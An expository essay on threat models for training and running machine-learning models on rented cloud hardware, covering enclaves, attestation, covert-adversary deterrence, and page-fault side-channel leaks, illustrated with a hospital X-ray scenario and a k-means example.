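# The Cloud Provider as Adversary in Outsourced Machine Learning

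## Training on rented machines and what the client must trust

Outsourced machine learning means training or running a model on someone else's computers. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's answers fit a large set of examples. Training a large model takes more computing power than most organisations own, so they rent it from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The client is the person or organisation that wants the model. The provider is the company that runs the machines, including its staff and anyone who has taken over its systems.

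A rented computer is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. A program called the hypervisor, which the provider controls, creates the virtual machines and divides the server among them. Ordinarily, the hypervisor can read and write everything in a virtual machine's memory. Microsoft researchers Baumann, Peinado and Hunt (2014) pointed out in *Shielding applications from an untrusted cloud with Haven* that this design protects the provider's software from the client's code but does not protect the client's data from the provider's software. The client therefore has to trust the provider not to read or alter that data.

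### Three hospitals and a rented data centre

Suppose that hospitals A, B and C each hold a collection of chest X-rays with their doctors' diagnoses. None has enough images to train a good diagnostic model alone, and none will show its patients' records to the other two. They agree on a training program and rent machines to run it on the combined data. This is called multi-party machine learning. *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) studies it on chips of the type described below. For now, suppose that the hospitals use no protections.

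Each hospital first uploads its images and diagnoses to the provider's storage, and one of them also uploads the program. Anyone operating the network along the way can read and alter the traffic, and anyone administering the storage can copy the records, delete some, or change "pneumonia" to "clear" in a few hundred rows. If the three hospitals share one account, hospital A's administrator can also open hospital B's records.

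Training then runs as a long series of small steps. At each step the program loads a batch of images into memory, computes the model's diagnoses, measures how far they fall from the doctors' diagnoses (this distance is the loss), and moves every parameter a little in the direction that shrinks the loss. In symbols:

θ ← θ − η ∇ℓ(y, f_θ(x))

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for the images, y for the doctors' diagnoses, f_θ(x) for the model's answers, ℓ for the loss and η for the step size. All of these are in readable form on the provider's server. An administrator who controls the hypervisor can copy the patients' records (x) or the model (θ). The administrator can also swap diagnoses, leave out hospital C's images to save machine time, or run a different program. Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022) warn in their survey *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* that a small malicious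 change to the training process can do large damage that is difficult or even impossible to detect.

A training job may run for days and servers fail, so the program periodically saves a checkpoint to disk, a file with the current parameters and whatever else it needs to resume. Each checkpoint is a complete copy of the model so far, and someone with access to the disk can steal it. They can also edit it and force a restart, and the program will resume from the edited file.

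When training ends, the hospitals download the model. The provider can keep a copy or deliver a different file under the same name. The hospitals could test the model they receive on X-rays they had held back, which would catch a plainly broken model but probably not one that misbehaves only on rare inputs.

The exposure continues after the download if the hospitals also run the model on rented machines. Each new patient's X-ray passes through the provider's memory, and so does the diagnosis on its way back. The provider can read or change either one. When the hospitals retrain on new cases a year later, the whole process starts again.

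Baumann and colleagues' list of possible attackers covers the provider's software, including firmware and management tools, and its staff, from system administrators to the cleaners and security guards who can touch the hardware. It also covers law enforcement bodies in any jurisdiction to which the provider may copy the data. Schuster, Costa and colleagues, in *VC3* (2015), also from Microsoft Research, were most concerned about a single malicious employee with administrator rights and about outsiders who exploit a flaw in the operating system or the hypervisor. Providers respond with background checks, access audits and separated networks. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, reply that such controls are administrative and leave the architecture unchanged, so a sufficiently privileged person can still read the memory. Their employer, Confidential.ai, publishes tools for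 an alternative to these controls, but the technical point seems right.

### Threat models and the trusted computing base

A security claim means little without a threat model, which names the assets worth protecting, the adversary's powers and goals, and the attacks that are out of scope. For the hospitals, the assets are the patient records, the trained parameters and the correctness of the training. The adversary aims to read the records and parameters or to corrupt the training.

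Threat models differ most in what they assume the provider can do. An honest-but-curious provider follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn what it can from what it sees. The hospitals need only secrecy against such a provider. If the provider may also change the program or the data, they need integrity as well, meaning some assurance that their program ran on their data. Baumann and colleagues built Haven for this harsher case, assuming an adversary that controls all of the provider's software and all of its hardware except the inside of the processor chip.

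A client can assume a hostile provider and still think well of Amazon or Microsoft. Asad and colleagues call the assumption a worst-case specification, because a protection that holds against a provider trying its hardest to defeat it also holds against one that is careless or has been broken into.

The exclusions matter as much as the attacker's powers, because an excluded attack can succeed without violating any guarantee. Haven does not guarantee that the program will run, since whoever owns the server can switch it off. It also excludes side channels, indirect signals such as timing or power consumption that can reveal secrets. VC3 excludes side channels too, along with attacks that analyze patterns in network traffic. Baumann and colleagues say the remaining trust is about the same as a client would need to keep its own hardware in a locked cage in someone else's building, where the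 landlord supplies power, cooling and a network connection.

A system's trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, an entry in the American standards agency's glossary, defines the term as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, across hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. A component is called trusted because it could compromise the client's security, whether or not it has earned any trust.

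In the unprotected job, the hospitals' trusted computing base includes the server hardware, the hypervisor, the management software and every person on the list above. Nobody outside the provider can inspect most of this. VC3 reduced the trusted computing base to the processor chip and the code that the client chose to run. Schuster and colleagues used it to run large data-processing jobs on Hadoop, a widely used system that splits a computation across many servers, while keeping Hadoop, the operating system and the hypervisor outside the trusted computing base.

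The size of the code a client must trust matters, but so does who controls it. A small, carefully written hypervisor could also isolate the hospitals' program, and it might contain fewer lines than the program itself. Schuster and colleagues objected that the provider would still control that hypervisor and would replace it with every upgrade, whereas the client picks and compiles its own code. The client therefore has some way to judge its own code but very little way to judge the hypervisor.

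### The gap that ordinary encryption leaves

The hospitals should encrypt their data and checkpoints, but standard encryption does not protect them during training. Encryption at rest makes a stolen disk or copied checkpoint unreadable without the key, and encryption in transit protects data on the network. A processor ordinarily cannot do useful arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the program has to decrypt each batch before training on it.

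This undermines the other two kinds of protection as well. To decrypt a batch, the program must hold the key in the same memory as the images. An administrator who can read that memory can take the key and decrypt everything on the disk. Some companies keep their keys in separate tamper-proof devices, but Baumann and colleagues noted that typical set-ups still decrypt the data briefly on ordinary servers to work on it, which exposes it again.

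Protecting data during computation is called encryption in use, or confidential computing. One method, fully homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the client would not have to trust the hardware to keep the data secret. Schuster and colleagues judged in 2015 that such techniques would slow general-purpose distributed jobs by orders of magnitude. The other method lets the processor decrypt the data, but only in a place that the provider's software cannot reach.

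### An enclave and its four-step handshake

That place is an enclave, a program or virtual machine that the processor isolates from all other software on the server, however privileged. It is also called a trusted execution environment. Haven and VC3 both built on Intel's design, Software Guard Extensions (SGX). The chip blocks any attempt to read or write the enclave's memory from outside. Before the enclave's data leaves the chip for ordinary memory, the chip encrypts it and adds a check value, so that loading the data raises an error if anyone has altered it. The hospitals' images are therefore readable only inside the chip.

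Isolation alone does not help a remote hospital, because the provider could run the program without an enclave and claim to have used one. Attestation lets the hospital check, using a statement signed by the chip that identifies the kind of chip and the code running in the enclave. The exchange takes four steps, described here for AMD's chips.

1. The chip measures the code. The provider's software loads the training program into a new enclave, and as it does so the chip computes a hash of what goes in. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice nobody can find two files that share one. The chip builds the fingerprint block by block: D′ = SHA-384(D, SHA-384(block), address, type, permissions), where SHA-384 is a standard hash function, D is the fingerprint so far and D′ the new one. One altered byte gives a different final value, and so does the same code in a different order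 or at a different address. The provider can tamper with the loading, but then the measurement will not match.

2. The chip signs the measurement. Inside the enclave the program makes a fresh pair of keys, a public one that locks and a private one that unlocks. It hands the chip a hash of the public key together with a random number that the hospital has just sent. The chip puts this hash and the measurement into one report and signs it, with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer fused into the silicon.

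3. The client checks the signature. Hospital A follows a chain of certificates from the signature back to the manufacturer's root certificate. It should keep its own copy of that root, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one. It then compares the measurement with the value it computed beforehand from the agreed program, which works only if everyone can build the program identically down to the last byte; a timestamp in the file is enough to spoil the match. It also rejects the report if debugging is switched on, if the chip's firmware is too old, or if its own random number is missing, since that would suggest a replay of an earlier report.

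4. The client releases its data key. Hospital A had encrypted its X-rays before the upload and kept the key at home. It now locks that key with the enclave's public key and sends it. Only the enclave can unlock it, and only there do the images become readable.

Hospitals B and C each carry out steps three and four, so neither has to rely on A. The enclave holds all three sets of images, and no hospital sees another's. VC3 follows the same sequence, except that the enclave generates a secret key and sends it to the client, encrypted with the client's public key, and the client uses that secret to send its own keys back. VC3 can also keep the program confidential. A small public program attests first and decrypts the client's private code only after the key arrives. That feature would be awkward for three parties who distrust one another, since each wants to read the code before handing over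 a key.

Clients have good reason to read the agreed code, because a measurement identifies the program but doesn't show whether it is any good. If the code contained a line that wrote every image to an open file, the chip would still measure it and sign the report. The report also doesn't cover what happens after the check, such as someone breaking into the program through a bug an hour later.

The signature also does not show where the chip is. Schuster and colleagues worried about an attacker who buys a genuine processor, spends months extracting its secrets in a laboratory, and then impersonates a machine in the provider's data centre. They therefore had the client also require a second signature, made with a key that the provider installs on each of its servers. An outsider with a cracked chip fails this check because they lack the provider's key, and the provider still cannot forge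 the chip's signature on its own.

Another gap opens when a job spreads over many servers. Each enclave protects its own memory, but the provider still carries the messages between enclaves and could drop some of the data or deliver it twice. VC3 gives every encrypted portion of the input an identifier. Each worker reports which identifiers it processed, and a final check accepts the result only if the reports cover the whole input exactly once. Hospital C could use this check to confirm that its X-rays had been processed. The basic protection slowed the benchmark jobs by a negligible amount on average, and an optional defence against memory errors in the client's own code added 4.5 or 8 percent, depending on its strength. These were data-processing jobs on ordinary processors, so they are only weak evidence of how much the protection would slow neural network training.

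### From SGX to the machines on sale

Intel designed SGX for small pieces of code written with its rules in mind. Haven put whole existing applications, the database SQL Server and the web server Apache, into an enclave unchanged. An application normally believes whatever the operating system tells it, and a hostile operating system can exploit that, for instance by reporting that a region of memory is free when it is already in use. Haven therefore places a version of Windows 8 inside the enclave with the application, plus a layer that checks every answer from outside. Chips with SGX reached the market only in 2015, so Baumann and colleagues worked on an emulator supplied by Intel and estimated the speed with their own model. Running applications unchanged made the trusted computing base much larger, by several orders of magnitude compared with VC3's, according to the VC3 paper.

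The enclaves that clients mostly rent today have gone further in Haven's direction. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) both turn an entire virtual machine into an enclave. AMD released SEV-SNP in 2021, and TDX reached cloud customers in 2023. The hospitals could move an ordinary Linux machine into either without rewriting their program, but they would have to trust all of that Linux system as well. Training a neural network also requires graphics processors, and Nvidia has sold ones with a protected mode since its H100 family.

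In SEV-SNP, a small separate processor on the same chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine, and the hypervisor never holds it. According to Asad and colleagues, the client must still trust AMD's manufacturing, its handling of the root keys and its firmware. The client must also trust the code it runs, and trust whoever physically hosts the server not to attack the running hardware with specialised equipment. In a public cloud, the same company usually hosts the server and operates the hypervisor, so the client must rely on that company not to attack the hardware even though the design protects against its hypervisor. By contrast, the 2014 threat model of Baumann and colleagues included an adversary who could probe the memory modules of a running server. For the three hospitals, this difference determines whether the product's promised protection covers a technician who spends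 an afternoon probing the server.

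## The adversary's powers and the chip it cannot open

The threat model that Ohrimenko and colleagues wrote in 2016 for jobs like the hospitals' includes the technician with the probe. They assumed an adversary that controls all the hardware and software in the data centre except the inside of the processor chips doing the training.

### The powers, one at a time

The adversary controls the network cards, the disks and the other chips on the motherboard. It can record, replay and change packets and files, and it can physically probe the memory. It runs the operating system and the hypervisor, so it controls the page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory. It may also collude with some of the clients.

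| Power | What it allows | Example from the hospitals' job |
|---|---|---|
| Network cards and packets | Recording, resending, altering or dropping messages | The provider keeps hospital B's encrypted upload from last year and sends it again in place of this year's |
| Disks and files | Copying files, or swapping them for older versions | Last week's encrypted checkpoint replaces tonight's |
| Other motherboard chips | Reading and writing memory without going through the processor | A doctored network card copies the memory that holds a batch of X-rays |
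| Physical probing | Recording the traffic between the processor and the memory modules | A technician logs every address the chip requests during an afternoon of training |
| Operating system and hypervisor | Starting, pausing and restarting the enclave, and answering its requests | The operating system reports that hospital C's file is empty |
| Page tables | Marking memory as absent, to see when the enclave wants it | The provider learns which part of a lookup table the program consulted for one patient |
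| Other clients | Using their data, their keys and their copy of the results | Hospital A hands over its own records so that the provider can separate them from C's |

The chip encrypts whatever leaves it, so an adversary that copies packets, files or memory gets only ciphertext. Replay is harder to stop, because an old file is genuine and decrypts correctly. In their work on VC3, Schuster and colleagues explained that an enclave cannot securely keep a record from one run to the next, since the adversary can restore an earlier version of the file and reset the system clock. A client who takes part in the start of every job can refuse to release its keys twice. VC3 also has a more convenient mode in which the encrypted keys travel with the job. In that mode, the adversary can rerun parts of an old job on the same processor as often as it likes, watching the enclave from outside each time.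 Schuster and colleagues suggested limiting the damage by writing the permitted inputs into the program itself. The hospitals would be better protected by having someone online when training starts than by using this mode.

The adversary can use page tables to track which parts of memory a program uses. If the operating system marks a page as absent, the enclave's next attempt to use it raises a fault, and the operating system learns which page it was, but not what it contains. To prevent this leak, Ohrimenko and colleagues rewrote five kinds of learning algorithm as data-oblivious programs, which access memory addresses that do not depend on secret data.

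If some clients help the provider, even a total for the combined data may need to be secret. VC3's adversary could use any number of other jobs in the same cloud, but in the hospitals' case an accomplice may have data in the same job. If A and B both help the provider, it can subtract their figures from any total, such as the number of pneumonia cases, to get C's. Hospital C therefore needs protection that holds even when it is the only honest party.

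### What the model leaves out

Ohrimenko and colleagues excluded from their threat model denial of service, power and timing analysis, malicious training code, leakage through the finished model, and attacks that open the chip.

The design could hardly avoid assuming that the adversary cannot open the chip, because the plaintext and the keys are both inside it. An adversary that opened the chip could read both, and could use the signing key to forge attestation reports for enclaves that do not exist, leaving the hospitals with no sign that anything was wrong. The hospitals must therefore trust the packaging of a device that the provider owns and can study for years. Schuster and colleagues assumed only that nobody opens the processors inside the provider's data centres. Their second signature stops an outsider with a cracked chip but not the provider, which could take a processor from its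 own racks to a laboratory, extract the key and add the second signature itself.

Denial of service is out of scope here, as it was in Haven, because whoever runs the server can always stop the job. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), a system for running AI programs on confidential hardware, excludes it for the same reason. The standard cryptographic definition of security against a malicious party, as Aumann and Lindell present it in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), similarly lets the adversary see its own output first and then decide whether the others get theirs. VC3 guarantees a correct and complete result if the job finishes. The hospitals could ask for little more, but they could still lose weeks of work if the provider stops the job. The provider could also make the protected service so unreliable that the hospitals give up and move to an ordinary virtual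 machine, where the provider can read everything. Mo and colleagues note that researchers have paid little attention to attacks on the availability of machine learning, probably because these resemble availability attacks on other systems.

Power and timing analysis exploits small differences in how much current a chip draws, or how long it takes, depending on the numbers it handles. An access pattern is a list of addresses, so a researcher can prove from the program that the list is the same for every secret input. Current and time also depend on the electronics of the particular chip, so a proof about the program cannot fully rule out leaks through them. That is a good reason to treat them separately, but excluding them leaves out a serious threat, since the provider owns the power supply and can time whatever it likes. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in Untrusted Clouds Made Simple*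 (Lee, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that the hardware already blocks all known attacks on SGX, including side channels. This appears to offer the client more than an exclusion does, but it depends on Intel having blocked those attacks and does not cover any that researchers discover later.

The fourth exclusion is malicious training code, which the hospitals can catch only by reading the program themselves. A modern training program draws on a large framework and many libraries, and I doubt any hospital would read all of them. Schuster and colleagues assume that the client's code never tries to leak secrets but may contain mistakes. A single mistake can leak data, because code inside an SGX enclave can also write to ordinary memory outside it, and a stray pointer could send a patient's record there. As an optional defence, VC3's compiler can insert a check before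 risky writes. The check consults a table with one bit for every eight bytes of enclave memory, which marks where writing is allowed.

The fifth exclusion is leakage through the finished model. Every hospital is supposed to receive the model, so isolation during training cannot keep its contents from them, or from a provider that works with one of them. Mo and colleagues sort the known attacks from least to most severe: learning whether a particular record was in the training data, inferring a private attribute of someone in the data, and reconstructing the records themselves. Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021), in *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments*, accordingly list two separate demands for a data owner to make, that the program respect the privacy of the data and that the resulting model contain no traces of it. The usual tool for the second is differential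 privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the result. An enclave can run a differentially private training program, but it cannot make an ordinary one private.

### How the list has moved since 2015

*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) moved the boundary from the general-purpose processor to an accelerator, a chip specialised for neural networks. The researchers, from Microsoft Research and the chip company Graphcore, assume an adversary that gains control earlier than the hospitals' adversary does. Once the design has gone to the factory, the adversary controls manufacturing and assembly, including the step that loads firmware and secrets into each device. After installation, it controls the server's software and has physical access to the server. The researchers trust only two sealed packages, the accelerator and a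 small security chip beside it.

Vaswani and colleagues wanted to protect against leaks through memory access patterns and against glitching, in which an attacker disturbs a chip so that it makes an error the attacker can exploit. The accelerator's design helps with the leaks because one enclave takes over the whole device, so no other program runs beside it, and the working data sits in roughly 900 megabytes of on-chip memory with a fixed access time. Their extensions to the accelerator added less than 5 percent to training time on a development board. But the prototype did not protect against everything in their threat model. Someone with a probe could attack the connection to the security chip, which was a separate component, or the links between accelerators, which carried unencrypted data. They say that later chips could close both gaps.

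Schambach and colleagues added a different kind of insider, the administrator of Kubernetes, a system many clouds use to manage programs across servers. This administrator can open a command line with full rights inside a running confidential virtual machine, even though the processor still keeps the hypervisor out. To prevent this access from exposing the application's data, they attest the application separately, release keys only to it, and switch off the features of the virtual machine's operating system that would let the administrator copy the application's memory.

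| | Schuster and colleagues, 2015 | Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2016 | Vaswani and colleagues, 2022 | Schambach and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server software | Hostile | Hostile | Hostile | Hostile |
| Physical probing outside the chip | Included | Included | Included for the server and its link to the accelerator | Included for memory |
| Access patterns | Excluded | Included | Included | Excluded |
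| Power and timing | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, with some mitigations |
| Glitching | Excluded | Not listed | Included | Not listed |
| Additional insiders | Users of other jobs | Other clients in the same job | Manufacturing and assembly staff | Kubernetes administrator |
| Trusted hardware | Processor | Processor | Accelerator and security chip | Processor and graphics processor |

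Access patterns were added to the list and later dropped, probably because the newer systems run whole virtual machines full of existing software that nobody is going to rewrite to hide its memory addresses. Schuster and colleagues gave an example of what such an exclusion can expose. If a job counts the votes in a two-candidate election and sends each candidate's votes to a different machine, anyone watching the network learns how the votes split, though not necessarily who won. The hospitals would have the same problem with a job that sorted patients by diagnosis.

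A threat model can include an attack that the hardware doesn't resist. Schambach and colleagues include memory probing in theirs and support AMD's SEV-SNP, whose security guarantees rely on the host not to carry out some physical attacks on a running server.

### Whom the adversary stands for

Few real attackers would have every power in the first table. A rogue administrator has the software powers and perhaps access to the disks, but one who works remotely may never touch a server. An intruder who breaks in through the operating system gains similar powers with even less physical access.

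A government order, by contrast, applies to the whole company. The issuing authority can direct the provider's staff to use any power they have, including physical ones, and may have its own laboratories. It might also forbid the provider to tell the client. An order to hand over patient records seems more likely than one to alter a diagnostic model, so confidentiality is probably the hospitals' main concern here.

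The provider may also sell a competing product. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer their own AI models as well as machines on which others can train theirs. A provider with its own diagnostic model could gain from copying the hospitals' model or training program, or from making their model slightly worse. Duy and colleagues distinguish the data owner, the owner of the model or program, and the owner of the platform. The hospitals hold the first two roles. If they instead sent X-rays to a company that ran its model on rented machines, the provider would hold secrets belonging to two parties, the hospitals' images and the company's weights.

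Planning for the strong adversary covers all of these cases, but the client may pay for protection against combinations of powers that never occur, such as an intruder who also has a probe on the memory.

### What security standards assume of the host

AI developers also have reason to care about this, because the weights of a leading model are expensive to produce and easy to use once stolen. In 2024 the American research institute RAND proposed five security levels for protecting weights. *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 as protection against cybercrime groups or insiders, and level 5 as protection for a developer that is a priority target for a nation state. According to SecurityWeek, RAND judged that some of the strongest measures could take five years to deploy, including hardware that decrypts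 weights for processing but keeps the decrypted weights inside.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to turn the top level into a standard. Its *Security Architecture* component calls for accelerators that control access to their own memory and can refuse the host regardless of what the host's software does. This is essentially the 2016 assumption about software, applied to accelerators. The component also calls for tamper protection around the compute cores and the accelerator's memory, where data is unencrypted, rather than assuming that the adversary cannot open the chip. Current commercial accelerators do not meet these requirements.

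Other standards work covers hostile providers in less depth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines existing security standards for a data centre with one owner and one tenant that trains frontier models. There the client and the provider are the same organisation, which rules out a rival provider and leaves insiders and intruders as the threats. The report's conclusions may not apply to a developer that rents computing power.

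IAPS, a policy institute, complained in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. That complaint is becoming out of date. The law firm Wiley reported in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that NIST had released a first public draft of an analysis of threats and security gaps in AI infrastructure. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) included RAND's level 3 standard and the level 5 work. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* describes a specification from ETSI, a European standards body, for platforms that host AI applications.

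IAPS also noted that a leading model's weights run to terabytes, which makes them harder to smuggle out unnoticed. Their size helps against an intruder who has to get past the provider's network monitoring, but it does little against the provider, which runs the monitoring and already has the disks.

A white paper from Anthropic on confidential inference (protecting users' data or a model's weights while the model answers requests) gives the provider a friendlier role. One section sets out what the service provider, typically a cloud company, guarantees to the other parties. A client can consistently accept such guarantees from a company that its threat model treats as hostile, provided that the client can check them, and attestation makes some of them checkable.

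### The argument from reputation

Many designs assume only an honest-but-curious provider. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the usual justification in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*. A cloud provider's business depends on customer trust, which "would be destroyed by any detected malicious tampering", so the provider has an economic reason to follow the procedure. Two of the researchers work at Tencent, which sells cloud services.

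Their system, Talaria, shows how much can depend on this assumption. It keeps a client's prompts and answers inside an enclave and sends only disguised numbers to the provider's ordinary graphics processors. Let E be the numbers that represent the prompt at some stage, and W the provider's secret weights. The enclave adds a random mask M and sends E + M. The graphics processor returns (E + M)W, and the enclave subtracts MW, which it computes from values prepared in advance, to get EW. In tests, Talaria cut the share of the prompt that an attacker could reconstruct from about 97.5 percent to 1.34 percent.

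Suppose the provider returns (E + M)W + Δ, where Δ is an error it chooses. The subtraction then leaves EW + Δ. The enclave continues with the wrong numbers, and nothing in these steps would reveal the change. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not defend against a fully malicious or compromised provider, and that doing so would require stronger mechanisms such as verifiable execution.

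The argument needs at least four premises. The first, that providers depend on trust, seems mostly right. Huang and colleagues note that JPMorgan, Citi and Goldman Sachs restricted their staff's use of chatbots over worries about confidential data, so large customers evidently react to the mere possibility of exposure. But restricting chatbot use is much easier than moving years of data and software out of a cloud, so cloud customers may put up with more before leaving.

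Customers would also have to leave once they knew about tampering, and that depends on whether they believe the accusation. A provider could blame a faulty server, a software bug or one dismissed employee, and a client with a strange result may be unable to show otherwise. Customers might also forgive a provider that was following a government order.

The third premise, implied by the word "detected", is that someone would notice the tampering. The threat of losing customers deters only tampering that is likely to be noticed, and the hospitals would probably miss a change that affects only rare inputs. The argument also conflicts with its own conclusion, because a provider caught reading its clients' prompts would lose customers too. If fear for its reputation were enough to keep the provider honest, it should also keep it from being curious. Reading often leaves fewer traces than tampering,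 but then deterrence depends on the chance of detection, and some tampering also leaves very few traces.

Finally, the argument assumes that whoever tampers cares about the provider's reputation, so it covers only tampering by the company itself. A rogue administrator may care a little, since he could lose his job. An intruder doesn't care, and a government may value the information far more than the provider's sales.

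Huang and colleagues give two further reasons for their choice. They argue that attestation already limits what the provider can do, which is true for the part of Talaria that runs in the enclave but not for the graphics processors outside it. They also note that earlier work makes the same assumption, which makes comparison easier but is not evidence about providers. Performance is a better reason. Schambach and colleagues ran a model of 8 billion parameters entirely on confidential hardware and measured a throughput overhead of 63 percent for single requests and 35 percent for batches of 64. For a low-stakes service, a client might reasonably accept the weaker assumption to avoid some of that overhead, but I would not do so for a diagnostic model.

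### A provider that cheats when it expects to get away with it

Aumann and Lindell proposed the covert adversary, which fits the reputation argument better. It is willing to cheat, but not if it is likely to be caught. They had in mind business, financial and political settings where nobody can assume honesty but exposure would be embarrassing and damaging. Nargis and Hasan's *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model* ranks it above the honest-but-curious adversary (also called passive or semi-honest) and below the malicious one, which may do anything.

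Security against a covert adversary comes with a number, the deterrence factor ε, between 0 and 1. If a party cheats, the honest parties detect it with probability at least ε. The cheating may still succeed, and the cheater may learn the others' secrets. Suppose that a successful or failed attempt brings the provider a gain G, and that getting caught costs it L. Cheating then pays whenever

G > εL

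If the provider's cheating is caught with probability ε = 1/2, a loss of more than twice the gain is enough to deter it. If ε is one in a million, the loss must be more than a million times the gain. Aumann and Lindell use the one-in-a-million figure to show why it isn't enough to assume that a party will avoid getting caught, because an adversary might accept such a tiny risk and learn everyone's inputs in nearly every run.

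The probability of getting caught also has to apply to each attempt to cheat. A provider that cheats in one job out of 100 has at most a 1 percent chance of getting caught per job, even with perfect detection. Aumann and Lindell therefore apply ε only to the jobs in which the provider cheats.

Their own protocol deters cheating with a spot check. One party prepares two scrambled copies of the computation, and the other picks one at random to unscramble and inspect, then uses the remaining one. A party that tampers with one copy is caught half the time, so ε = 1/2. Using ten copies raises ε to 9/10. In its weakest version, the two-copy protocol needs about twice the work and communication of one that assumes honest-but-curious parties, and far less than the protocols of the time for malicious ones.

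Rented training has no such detection rate built in, but the hospitals could create one. Suppose they repeat a random 1 percent of the training steps on their own computer, the results are exactly reproducible, and the provider cannot predict which steps they will pick. They would catch a single altered step only 1 percent of the time. If the provider had to alter 100 steps, they would catch at least one about 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). The protection the hospitals get from the provider's reputation would then depend on how many steps a useful attack needs to alter.

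Detection hurts the provider only if other people believe it. In the basic covert model, the honest party may know that the other side cheated and still be unable to convince a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate that the honest party receives when it detects cheating and can publish without revealing its own data. A dishonest client cannot forge one to frame an innocent provider. Public humiliation or legal consequences are then expected to deter cheating even when ε is small. Attestation is less useful for this purpose. The hospitals can show anyone a valid report, because the chip signed it, but a missing or invalid report proves only that something went wrong, and the provider can always blame a misconfigured server.

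## Learning the data without breaking the encryption

A provider that only wants to read the hospitals' records doesn't need to alter the computation, so spot checks on the results won't catch it. Even if the enclave works as Intel designed it and nobody breaks the encryption, the provider still controls the page tables, so it can see which parts of memory the program uses and in what order. For many programs, that is enough to work out the data.

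### What page faults give away

When an enclave faults on a page that the operating system has marked as absent, SGX reports the page number but hides the position within the page. The provider therefore learns only which block of memory, usually 4 kilobytes, the program tried to access.

Xu, Cui and Peinado (2015), in *Controlled-Channel Attacks*, showed otherwise by attacking Haven, which Peinado had helped to design. The attacker first runs the same public program on its own machine with known inputs and notes which sequences of pages correspond to which events. During the victim's run, it blocks the relevant pages, logs each fault, unblocks the page so that the program can continue, and blocks the previous page again. If two functions share a page, the attacker can usually tell them apart by the one or two pages that the program visited just before. Most side-channel attacks have to average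 out noise over many runs of the same computation. A single run was enough here because the attacker is the operating system and controls almost everything that could cause noise.

They tried this on three widely used libraries. FreeType draws text, and each letter takes a different number of page faults to draw. The attack used these counts to recover all 39,719 words of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* without an error in any of ten runs. Hunspell checks spelling by looking up each word in a table, and the pages it visits depend on the word. The attack recovered 88.8 percent of the book's words exactly, or about 96 percent counting words missing a prefix or suffix. libjpeg decompresses images in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and takes a shortcut for rows and columns that need little work. The attack can estimate the detail in each block from its number of faults, and so produce a rough outline of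 the picture. If the hospitals stored their X-rays as JPEG files and decompressed them inside the enclave, the provider might get an outline of every patient's chest.

The attack made spell-checking the whole book on Haven take about 25 times as long as usual, but that was still only 2.94 seconds, which a client could easily attribute to a busy server. Loading the program at random addresses didn't help, because the first two code faults in each component were enough to identify it. Suppressing the faults would not fully prevent the attack either, since the operating system can also detect page accesses through other side effects of address translation. Xu and colleagues pointed out that programmers could rewrite their code so that its memory accesses do not depend on secrets. That may slow the code down, and it gives up Haven's main attraction, the ability to run existing applications unchanged.

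### A clustering job with six patients

Training programs leak in the same way. A simple example is k-means, a learning algorithm that sorts points into k clusters. It starts with a guess at the centre of each cluster, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

Suppose the hospitals run k-means with two clusters on six patients, each with one laboratory reading, starting from centres of 1 and 4.

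| Patient | Hospital | Reading | Cluster in first pass | Cluster in second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | Low | Low |
| 2 | A | 9 | High | High |
| 3 | B | 3 | High | Low |
| 4 | B | 1 | Low | Low |
| 5 | C | 10 | High | High |
| 6 | C | 6 | High | High |

Ordinary code keeps a running total and a count for each cluster. For each patient, it finds the nearer centre and adds the reading to that cluster's total only. In the first pass, the low cluster receives 2 and 1, for an average of 1.5, and the high cluster receives 9, 3, 10 and 6, for an average of 7. In the second pass, patient 3 moves to the low cluster because their reading is closer to 1.5 than to 7. The new averages are 2 and about 8.3, and the third pass changes nothing.

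Assume that each cluster's total sits on its own page. Six single readings would not need that much room, but real records have hundreds of values each, and a total for images of 784 pixels takes up most of a page. The provider cannot read any of the numbers, but in the first pass it sees the program update these pages:

low, high, high, low, high, high

In the second pass, it sees:

low, high, low, low, high, high

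The provider knows how many patients are in each group, which patients belong together, and that patient 3 is probably near the border, but it does not yet know which page is "low" and which is "high". If hospital A is helping the provider, hospital A can reveal that its own two patients had readings of 2 and 9, which is enough to tell the pages apart. Together they can conclude that both of hospital C's patients are in the high group. If a high reading indicates a disease, they have learned both patients' diagnoses.

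The data-oblivious version updates both clusters for every patient and keeps only one of the changes. Let x be the patient's reading, and let m_j be 1 if cluster j has the nearest centre and 0 otherwise. For each cluster j, the program computes

total_j ← total_j + m_j x

count_j ← count_j + m_j

For patient 1, the low total becomes 0 + 1 × 2 = 2 and the high total becomes 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. For patient 2, the low total stays at 2 + 0 × 9 = 2 and the high total becomes 0 + 1 × 9 = 9. The program writes back both totals each time, so in every pass the provider sees twelve updates alternating between low and high, whatever the readings are.

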